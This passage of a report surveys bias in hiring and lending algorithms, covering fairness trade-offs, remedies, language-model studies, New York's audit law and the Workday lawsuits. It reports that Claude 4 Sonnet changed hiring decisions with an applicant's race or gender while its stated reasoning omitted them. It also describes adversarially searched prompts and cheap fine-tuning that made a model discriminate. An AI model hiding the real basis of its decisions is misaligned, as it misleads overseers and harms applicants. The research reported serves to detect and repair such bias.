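- A score means the same thing in each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out to be positive cases.
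- People who are positive cases have the same average score in each group.
- People who are negative cases have the same average score in each group.

A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups have the same share of positive cases. It can nearly meet all three only if one of these conditions nearly holds. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign, so replacing a model with recruiters does not avoid the conflict.

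The right measure of bias depends on which mistakes do the most harm. For a care programme, the worst mistake may be to overlook sick patients, so a hospital could aim to identify the same share of sick patients in each group. A fraud investigator might care more that the share of innocent people wrongly accused is the same in each group. But all these measures rely on recorded outcomes, such as arrests, which may reflect bias.

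### Constraining training and moving the cut-off

Once developers have chosen a measure, they can build it into training by penalising the model for the gap as well as for its errors:

total penalty = error rate + λ × gap between groups

λ (lambda) sets how much weight training gives to the gap. Suppose one model has an error rate of 10% and a gap of 18 points, while another has an error rate of 11% and a gap of 6 points. With λ at 0, training favours the first model. With λ at 0.2, the penalties (error rate plus λ times the gap) are 13.6 and 12.2, so training favours the second. The formula makes the trade-off between accuracy and the gap explicit, but someone still has to choose λ.

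Rambachan and colleagues argue against constraining the predictions. They cite theoretical results in which a preference for equal outcomes should change only the rule for selecting people, because restricting the model can discard useful information. On this view, developers should train the most accurate model they can and then adjust the cut-offs. They acknowledge that the results depend on assumptions that may not hold, since many organisations have not precisely defined the outcome they want.

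Changing a cut-off is technically the easiest repair because it requires no retraining. The payroll firm, whose model-assisted screening advanced 60% of men and 42% of women, could in principle lower the pass mark for women until the rates matched. In the United States, however, this may be illegal, since the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex.

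The firm could instead lower the pass mark for everyone. If scores alone decide who advances, and men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, a pass mark that admits 84% of men would admit about 71% of women. The impact ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.84. The recruiter would then have many more applications to read, and any bias of her own would matter more. The gap in scores would remain, and it would put women at a disadvantage again if she ranked applicants by score.

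### Searching for an equally accurate model

Two models can be equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. Suppose each wrongly rejects 40 capable applicants. The first rejects 25 women and 15 men, and the second rejects 20 of each. If the models are otherwise alike, an employer loses nothing by choosing the second.

To find a less discriminatory model, developers train many versions with different inputs, settings or random starting weights. They discard those that are clearly less accurate than the best, then choose the one with the smallest gap between groups from the rest. This search can turn up the less discriminatory alternative that decides a US disparate impact case. The same model and cut-off also apply to everyone.

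The timing of the search may also matter. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that discarded the results of a promotion exam because few minority candidates had scored well enough. The court said that employers may consider how to make a test fair before they give it, but that discarding results because of race requires strong evidence that using them would be unlawful. An employer therefore takes less legal risk if it compares models before using one on real applicants.

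A remedy that works in testing may not work on real applicants. If developers compare hundreds of models on the same test data, the smallest gap between groups may be due to chance, so they need to check that model on fresh data. Real applicants may also differ from the people in the test. Some of pymetrics' models still showed adverse impact after the vendor had tried to remove group differences.

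### Instructing a language model to be fair

An employer that uses someone else's language model can't choose its target or training data, but it can tell the model to ignore race and sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions work outside a simple experiment. They gave models real IT résumés under names that suggested different races and genders, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

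The instructions seemed to work with a simple prompt, and the racial gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for the open-weight model Mistral Small grew from 2 percentage points to 11. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

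The researchers suspected that Meta's statements about diversity had caused the bias, but it stayed about the same size after they removed those statements. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the bias, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test the instruction to reason, find no bias, and then bring the bias back by adding an ordinary hiring requirement.

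The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, without mentioning either in its reasoning.

More recent evidence also counts against relying on instructions. Hoffstedde and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four other models to disregard names and gender completely. The preference for women fell by only 0.02 points, which could be due to chance. They tried only one wording, and a difference of 0.16 points on a ten-point scale would change few decisions unless candidates were close to the cut-off. In an earlier test, Gerszberg and colleagues asked older models for fair evaluation in line with company values of diversity, equity and inclusion. That did not consistently reduce bias either, and with one of their corrective prompts a model was up to three times as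 likely to hire women as men.

Asking a model for an explanation is no more reliable as a remedy. In Tan and colleagues' study, it reduced the differences between groups in some models and increased them in others.

Another approach uses the language model only to extract relevant facts, such as years of experience, into a fixed form. An ordinary program then makes the decision by applying written rules to those facts. This approach resembles a structured interview. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested it on short descriptions of cases in ten fields, including hiring and lending. They changed irrelevant details, such as a name, the prestige of a source or the wording of a statistic, and counted how often the decision changed.

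The method reduced such changes in decisions in seven of nine models, with a median reduction of 49% across all nine. In hiring, it eliminated them. But GPT-5.2 became less consistent, with changes rising from 3.7% to 6.2% of cases, probably because it did not extract the facts reliably. The test provides little evidence about race or gender in particular, because names and other demographic details had changed only 2.2% of decisions before the method was applied, less than the roughly 5% that changed after trivial edits.

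### What post-training leaves behind

Developers of language models can also use post-training to discourage biased answers. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) examined whether such training removes bias inside the model as well as from its answers. They gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Google's Gemma 3. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. The model approved 27.3% of the applications with names suggesting a white applicant and 27.1% of those with names suggesting a Black applicant, so a name-swap test would have found no racial bias.

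However, the names still affected the model's internal processing. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text as a list of numbers called activations. The average difference between the activations for Black and white names grew through most of the layers and almost vanished in the last one. When the researchers strongly magnified this difference and added it to the middle layers, the model denied nearly all of 32 white-named applications it had previously approved. Adding the opposite signal to denied Black-named applications had little effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, the bias in these tests was in the opposite direction.

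No ordinary mortgage application would magnify a signal in this way, so the experiment shows a weakness rather than discrimination in use. Two other tests are closer to real use. In the first, the researchers used a second language model to search for instructions that would produce a racial gap without asking for one. The most effective instruction was to favour applicants with high social credibility, judged partly by name and region. Given this instruction, Gemma approved 38% of white-named and 10% of Black-named applications. Another instruction, about applicants who fit a familiar mould, produced a gap of only 2 percentage points.

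In the second test, Tripathy and Buckmann trained the model to discriminate by adjusting 5,888 of its 12 billion parameters, for less than a dollar of computing time. The training was deliberate, but they cite research in which further training for other purposes accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. An employer that adapts a model to its own vacancies therefore needs to retest it afterwards.

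Post-training may also overcorrect for bias. The reversed racial gaps that Gao and colleagues found in models released after 2023 are consistent with this, as are the results of *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which tested six models on three tasks. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minority candidates. The paper suggests overcorrection in post-training as one possible explanation but did not test it. If that explanation is right, the overcorrection does not extend to every group, since the models in Tan and colleagues' Singapore study favoured Chinese and Caucasian men over Malay and Indian women.

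### Editing a model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks tried to neutralise the internal signals for race and gender instead of telling the model to ignore them. Their method works as follows:

1. Give the model simple invented texts that differ in the race or gender of the person described, and record the activations at each layer.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, and rescale the result to get a "direction" that tracks race or gender.
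3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model processes a résumé, move its activations to the midpoint and leave everything else unchanged.

For one characteristic, the formula is:

edited activations = original activations − (position − midpoint) × direction

Suppose texts about white people average 3 along the race direction and texts about Black people average −1. The midpoint is 1, so the edit sets every résumé's value in that direction to 1. The edit applies the same rule to everyone, unlike a method that sets a separate cut-off for each group.

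In four open-weight models, the edit reduced gaps of up to 11 points to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the clue was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college rather than a name, although the researchers had derived the direction from other texts. The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by half a point or less for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two versions of Gemma 3.

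This is the strongest evidence for any repair to a language model, but it comes from simulated decisions without detailed job descriptions. The edit addressed only bias between Black and white candidates and between men and women. Karvonen and Marks did not check whether it changed how the model treated older or disabled candidates.

That omission matters because a repair for bias about one characteristic can worsen bias about another. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four repairs to ten small models, each time targeting race, religion, gender or profession. Their test measured whether a model prefers stereotypical sentences and whether it can recognise irrelevant ones. The score combining these two measures improved significantly for the target in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly in 31.5% of the checks on other characteristics.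 Some of those losses reflect poorer language ability rather than more bias. The models were also much smaller than most of those that Karvonen and Marks edited, and the edits were cruder. Post-training can have a similar effect. Bone and colleagues found that callbacks for Black candidates rose slightly after post-training, while the age gap widened.

Reducing the differences between groups inside a model does not guarantee fairer results. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) tested models that recommend films, books and games. They reduced, by up to a factor of eight, the internal difference between prompts that described users from different groups, but the recommendations differed more in every condition tested. The stakes are lower than in hiring, but the result is a reason not to judge a remedy by a model's activations alone. Conversely, *Who Do Language Models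 Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that internal signals that influence small models' hiring decisions differed between groups, although hiring rates did not differ significantly. Testing both the internals and the decisions is useful, but the decisions matter more because they affect applicants.

### Is AI bias easier to fix?

AI bias can be easy to fix when developers know its cause and control the model. They can change a target without persuading thousands of people to think differently. They can then rerun the same test cases that day to see whether the repair failed, whereas a company that trains its managers may need months to find out whether their decisions have changed.

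Bias is harder to correct in language models. The simplest repair, adding an instruction to the prompt, can fail when the employer changes the rest of the prompt. Editing the model is the most effective repair, but it requires access to the model's weights. Karvonen and Marks found bias in commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but could test their edit only on models with public weights. An employer that rents a commercial model can remove names, apply fixed rules to extracted facts or switch to another model, but it usually has to rely on the supplier to change the model itself.

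The organisation with access must also want to make the repair. If a hospital prefers to predict cost because it wants to control spending, better engineering alone will not remove the bias. The manufacturer of the health-care algorithm cooperated, but another company could decide that a fairer target was too expensive. Access and willingness are not always enough. Amazon fully controlled its recruiting tool and tried to repair it, but could not be confident that the repair had worked.

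The evidence also does not show how these remedies affect organisations' final decisions about real people. The tests on language models used simulated applicants, and the effects of the health-care correction are known only for scores. Mullainathan's claim is therefore well supported for the scores of a model whose developers can find the cause of its bias, but nobody has yet shown that repairing a model improves an organisation's final decisions more than the best change to a human procedure does.

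## What bias audits, regulators and courts have found

Most of the tests and repairs described so far depended on an organisation's willingness to cooperate. Many organisations are unwilling, so they need a legal reason to look for bias. Regulators and courts examine staff decisions mainly after someone complains. Some governments have begun to require checks on algorithms in advance, which should be practical because algorithms are easy to test. However, the checks introduced so far have been narrow, and New York City has barely enforced its rules, which are the best known.

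### How the law polices staff

In the United States, an applicant who suspects that a private employer discriminated against her usually has to file a charge with the EEOC before she can sue. She has 180 days to file, or 300 where a state or local agency enforces a similar law. If she sues, discovery (when each side must hand over relevant evidence) can give her the firm's emails, interview notes and files on other applicants. She can then look for men who advanced with weaker qualifications, or for a statistical gap between how men and women fared. Civil-rights groups also send testers, who pose as applicants much as researchers do in matched-application experiments.

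This system's weakness is that it relies on the person who knows least to complain. A woman rejected by the payroll firm does not know that it advances 60% of men and 42% of women, so she may never complain.

Few laws require employers to routinely check their staff's hiring decisions. Private US employers with at least 100 employees report their workforce each year by job category, race and sex, but these reports leave out rejected applicants. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should keep records of the impact of every selection procedure, including interviews, but they don't have to publish the results or hire an auditor.

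Pay is an exception, because the European Union's pay transparency directive will require employers with 100 or more workers to report their gender pay gaps, in stages from 2027. An employer must review pay jointly with workers' representatives if a category of workers has a gap of at least 5% that is not objectively justified and the employer does not correct it within six months. The duty is the same whether managers or a formula set the pay.

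Human decisions are also hard to challenge collectively. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women alleged that local managers had used their discretion to favour men in pay and promotion. The US Supreme Court refused to let them sue as a class because they had not shown a common reason for millions of separate decisions. It added that a biased test given to every applicant could support a class action. A hiring model used by many employers may resemble such a test.

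### What New York City's bias audit calculates

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is the best-known attempt to check algorithms before anyone complains. An employer may use a covered tool to screen job candidates or employees up for promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, calls the law the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

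If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If it gives scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The city's rules illustrate this with an invented tool that rates "culture fit". These are some of the results:

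| Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 92 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| All women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| White men | 20 | 35% | 0.47 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

The comparison by sex passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for Asian women is far below the threshold. That ratio is based on only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median, so chance could explain much of the result. Local Law 144 does not require a significance test or set a pass mark. An employer with these results could publish them and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it might still be breaking discrimination law.

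An audit that compares scoring rates can also miss disparities in who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 500 in each group score above the median. The audit reports an impact ratio of 1.00. But the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, of whom 150 come from group A and 50 from group B. The interview rates are therefore 15% for group A and 5% for group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33.

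The selection rate has a different flaw: it can mix the model's decisions with the staff's. In the rules' example, 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 are "selected for an interview after use of an AEDT" (automated employment decision tool). If a recruiter chose those 40 after seeing the scores, the rate reflects both the model and the recruiter. The recruiter's choices could therefore hide bias in the model or make a fair model look biased. The audit also does not test whether scores predict performance, so it cannot show whether a gap between groups is justified.

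### Which tools escape

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool meets this definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. If the payroll firm's recruiter based 40% of her decision on the score and 60% on her own reading of the application, the law would not apply. If she opened only the 50 files with the highest scores, the law should apply, because the score alone would rule out everyone else.

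Many employers probably don't know which of these describes their recruiters, and the law leaves them to judge. It also defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job, so it appears to leave out tools that search databases for people to contact, like the one at Jobindex. The audit covers race, ethnicity and sex but not age or disability.

Employers must give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using a covered tool, but a general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process. The rules explicitly do not require employers to offer one, although some summaries describe this provision as a right to opt out.

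### What employers published

*Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting this result, since an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit is breaking the law, has decided that its tool is exempt, or does not use such a tool.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software, though not all such software would fall under the law.

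About 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the finding in *Null Compliance* that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. The 13 distinct reports in that earlier study contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each, so even if few ratios are low, many audits will include one. The low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found all involved race, or race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

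Missing data makes even these figures doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of rates a group could have if everyone in the unknown category belonged to it:

lowest possible rate = known selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown)

highest possible rate = (known selected + unknown) ÷ (known applicants + unknown)

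Another worked example in the city's rules has 390 Black applicants, of whom 170 advanced, and 250 applicants of unknown race or sex. The reported impact ratio is 0.84. If all 250 were Black, the rate for Black applicants could be as low as 170 ÷ 640, or 27%, if none of the 250 advanced, and as high as 420 ÷ 640, or 66%, if they all did. White applicants advanced at a rate of 52%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

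By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the applicants whose group is unknown will not all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits had little connection with the tool's real use. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. One auditor generated the scores with a random-number function, so the tool could not affect the result. Other audits pooled data from several employers without showing how much came from the employer that posted the audit. The pooled average can hide a gap at that employer, as it did in the pymetrics records. Audits often lacked a version number for the tool, so readers could not tell whether a change in results between 2023 and 2024 came from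 a new model or from different applicants.

### Why enforcement failed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In a December 2025 review covering July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, judged the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, the department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

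The department relied on complaints, and in June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that it had not received many. One reason may be that complaints didn't get through, since 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Another is that applicants don't know enough to complain. *New Research*, Consumer Reports' account of its study with Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits and notices.

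In the same appearance, Mayuga told the council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mullainathan's claim that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people depended on having trained auditors and a well-funded regulator, and New York passed the law without providing either.

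The penalties are also small for a large employer. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Using one unaudited tool for thirty days would cost at most $44,000, before any penalties for missing notices. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

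### *Mobley v. Workday*: can applicants sue the supplier?

Workday sells software that thousands of organisations use to manage hiring. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer rejected him.

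US employment law mainly regulates employers, and Workday neither employed Mobley nor rejected him in its own name. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday may be the employers' agent. She found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to the law firm Akin Gump (2026). She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited people for jobs.

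On this theory, liability depends on how much the software contributes to the decision. Workday would be no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet if its platform only applied criteria the employer had chosen, but it takes part in the decision if its own model recommends some candidates over others.

On May 16, 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim against Workday. It covers those who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday objected that employers can switch its features on or off and that any bias might be the employers' own. The judge replied that the applicants can litigate together how far a gap comes from the employers' preferences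 rather than Workday's algorithms, citing the Supreme Court's remark in *Dukes* about a biased test.

This gives applicants an advantage that the women who sued Wal-Mart lacked, but the advantage is provisional. At this stage, plaintiffs need little more than plausible allegations, and if they succeed, the court only notifies other people so that they can join the case.

### What Workday had to hand over

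Kleinberg and colleagues argued that algorithms make discrimination easier to prove if investigators can get the data. Two rulings of May 29, 2026 in *Mobley* made such data harder to get. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge let Workday withhold the data from its bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice.

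The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants, because she was not persuaded that Workday controlled it. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. So applicants can sue the company that made the model and still struggle to get the records needed to test it.

Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays confidential. That is sensible legal advice, but it lets the organisation best placed to find a bias keep the evidence from the people the bias affects.

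### The rulings of 2026 and the hearing in March 2027

In March 2026 Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants, HR Dive reported. On June 22 she ruled on another motion to dismiss. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that she allowed claims under California's civil rights law because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state. The ruling could let applicants from other states use California law.

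The judge also let one plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, pursue a disability claim. The plaintiff alleges that the tools can use medical leave, or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, as proxies to infer poor health. The judge dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck out a theory that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the tools in its own hiring. She rejected both because the plaintiffs had added them without permission, so she did not rule on their merits.

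On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. In the filings, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections and did not analyse age, because the data obtained in discovery contained no ages.

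Workday also points out that people reported the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly have been rejected wherever they applied. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' success before and after an employer switched a feature on, then compare any change with the change at employers that left it off. The study of banks that automated their lending used this design.

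Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has ruled on whether Workday's tools are biased. The judges have decided which claims can continue, who can be told about the case and what evidence Workday must produce.

### The case against Eightfold

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a proposed class action filed in California in January 2026, challenges secrecy in candidate scoring and does not require proof of bias. Two job applicants allege that Eightfold compiles information about candidates and scores them for employers, and that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. If a court agrees, applicants would gain rights similar to those people have over their credit reports, including the right to see the report and dispute errors. Applicants who could see their scores and the data behind them would also be much better able to tell whether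 they have a discrimination case.

### US law in December 2026

The federal government has withdrawn from much of this field. An executive order of April 23, 2025 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law, and in June 2026 the Justice Department issued its opinion against the Uniform Guidelines. The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in his case, citing guidance on AI and adverse impact that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

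Neither the order nor the opinion repeals the Civil Rights Act, so applicants can still sue over disparate impact, but they now have to gather the evidence and pay for the case themselves. The change probably matters more for decisions made by algorithms than for those made by staff, because a model that never receives race or sex as an input will more often produce disparate impact than provable disparate treatment.

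States have passed their own rules, which differ in what they demand:

- **Illinois.** Since January 1, 2026, the state's Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses, as Washington Legal Foundation (2026) summarises. The ban covers AI that has a discriminatory effect, whatever the employer intended, and the use of zip codes as a proxy for a protected group.
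- **Colorado.** A 2024 act would have obliged organisations to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Before it took effect, the state replaced it with SB 26-189, signed on May 14, 2026, which drops that duty, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The new act requires notice, record-keeping and human review where automated tools "materially influence" important decisions. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).
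- **Connecticut.** Under SB 5, employers have been unable since October 1, 2026 to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. An applicant still has to prove discrimination, but the employer cannot escape liability by blaming the software.

The Illinois and Connecticut provisions cover responsibility for a biased result, and Colorado's mainly cover transparency. None of the provisions described here requires a comparison of selection rates to be published regularly, as New York City's law does.

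### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems for hiring, credit scoring and access to essential public services as high-risk. Their developers must use training and test data that is relevant and sufficiently representative, and must examine it for bias. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. Without knowing who belongs to each group, nobody can measure a gap between groups, a problem that weakened the New York audits.

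Developers must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and organisations that use it must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These people should be able to disregard or reverse an output, though the experiments with AI advice show that people do not always use this power well.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for hiring, lending and similar uses. Even then, most developers of hiring systems will be able to assess their own compliance, and they will not have to publish impact ratios.

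These rules impose duties on firms that use models, but not on firms that leave the same decisions to people. If the payroll firm's recruiter works alone and advances women at 0.70 times the rate of men, neither Local Law 144 nor the AI Act requires anyone to measure it. If the firm replaces her with a model whose ratio is 0.85, it becomes subject to audit, notice or oversight requirements. Stricter rules for models make sense where one model affects far more people than one recruiter. But a firm could escape these requirements by returning to a more biased human process, so a law meant to reduce discrimination would do better to require the same outcome statistics for human and model decisions.

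### Records that separate the model from the staff

The law seldom requires all the records needed to find out where a bias came from, so an organisation has to decide to keep them. For each application, it should store the following:

| Record | What it lets an investigator check |
|---|---|
| The inputs exactly as the model received them, including any written instructions | Whether changing a name or a proxy changes the score |
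| The model's version, settings and cut-off | Whether an update created the gap |
| The score, and whether the recruiter saw it before deciding | Whether the score could have influenced her |
| The action taken, by whom and when | Whether staff treated men and women with the same score alike |
| The reason, written at the time | Whether staff applied it equally to other applicants |
| The outcome, including later job performance | Whether the scores and the hiring bar were justified |

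The organisation also needs data on applicants' protected characteristics, given voluntarily and stored where recruiters cannot see it. Without this data, it would have the same problem as the expert in *Mobley* who had no ages to analyse.

Suppose the payroll firm's impact ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.70 in March. The log shows that the supplier installed a new version on March 1. The firm runs January's applications through both versions, and the new one gives the women lower scores. The recruiter's treatment of men and women with equal scores has not changed, so the update is the likely cause.

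US federal rules require private employers to keep hiring records for one year, or longer once someone files a discrimination charge. California requires employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The EU's AI Act will require organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. Six months is too short to learn how well new employees perform, so a firm that wants to check its model's accuracy should keep the records for several years, within the limits of privacy law.

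### Who acts on a finding, and how a rejected person can appeal

An audit changes nothing unless someone has to respond to it. The payroll firm should name a person outside the hiring team who receives the figures, can suspend the tool and can require recruiters to change their procedure. It should decide in advance which results will trigger action, for example a ratio below 0.8 or a statistically significant gap, because a manager who has already seen the result will be tempted to explain it away. The firm also needs a contract that requires the supplier to investigate if its model is the cause, and that lets the firm stop using the model in the meantime.

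The rights of people who are rejected depend heavily on where they live and what they applied for. US credit law entitles rejected borrowers to the specific reasons, whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. Job applicants generally have no such right, which is part of what the plaintiffs in *Kistler* want to change. Colorado's new act provides for human review of some automated decisions from January 2027.

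In the EU, data protection law gives people the right to contest a significant decision made solely by automated means and to have a person review it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The rule may therefore still apply to an employer whose recruiter approves whatever the model recommends. Once its high-risk rules apply, the AI Act will also entitle people to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

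An employer can offer an appeal before the law requires it. The rejection message should say whether a model scored the application, give the main reason for the rejection and name someone to contact. The applicant can then correct errors, such as the software failing to read a payroll certificate. A different employee should judge the corrected application before seeing the old score or the first recruiter's decision, since either could influence the result. The firm should record successful appeals by group and by cause, because several similar corrections may reveal a fault that also affected people who never appealed.
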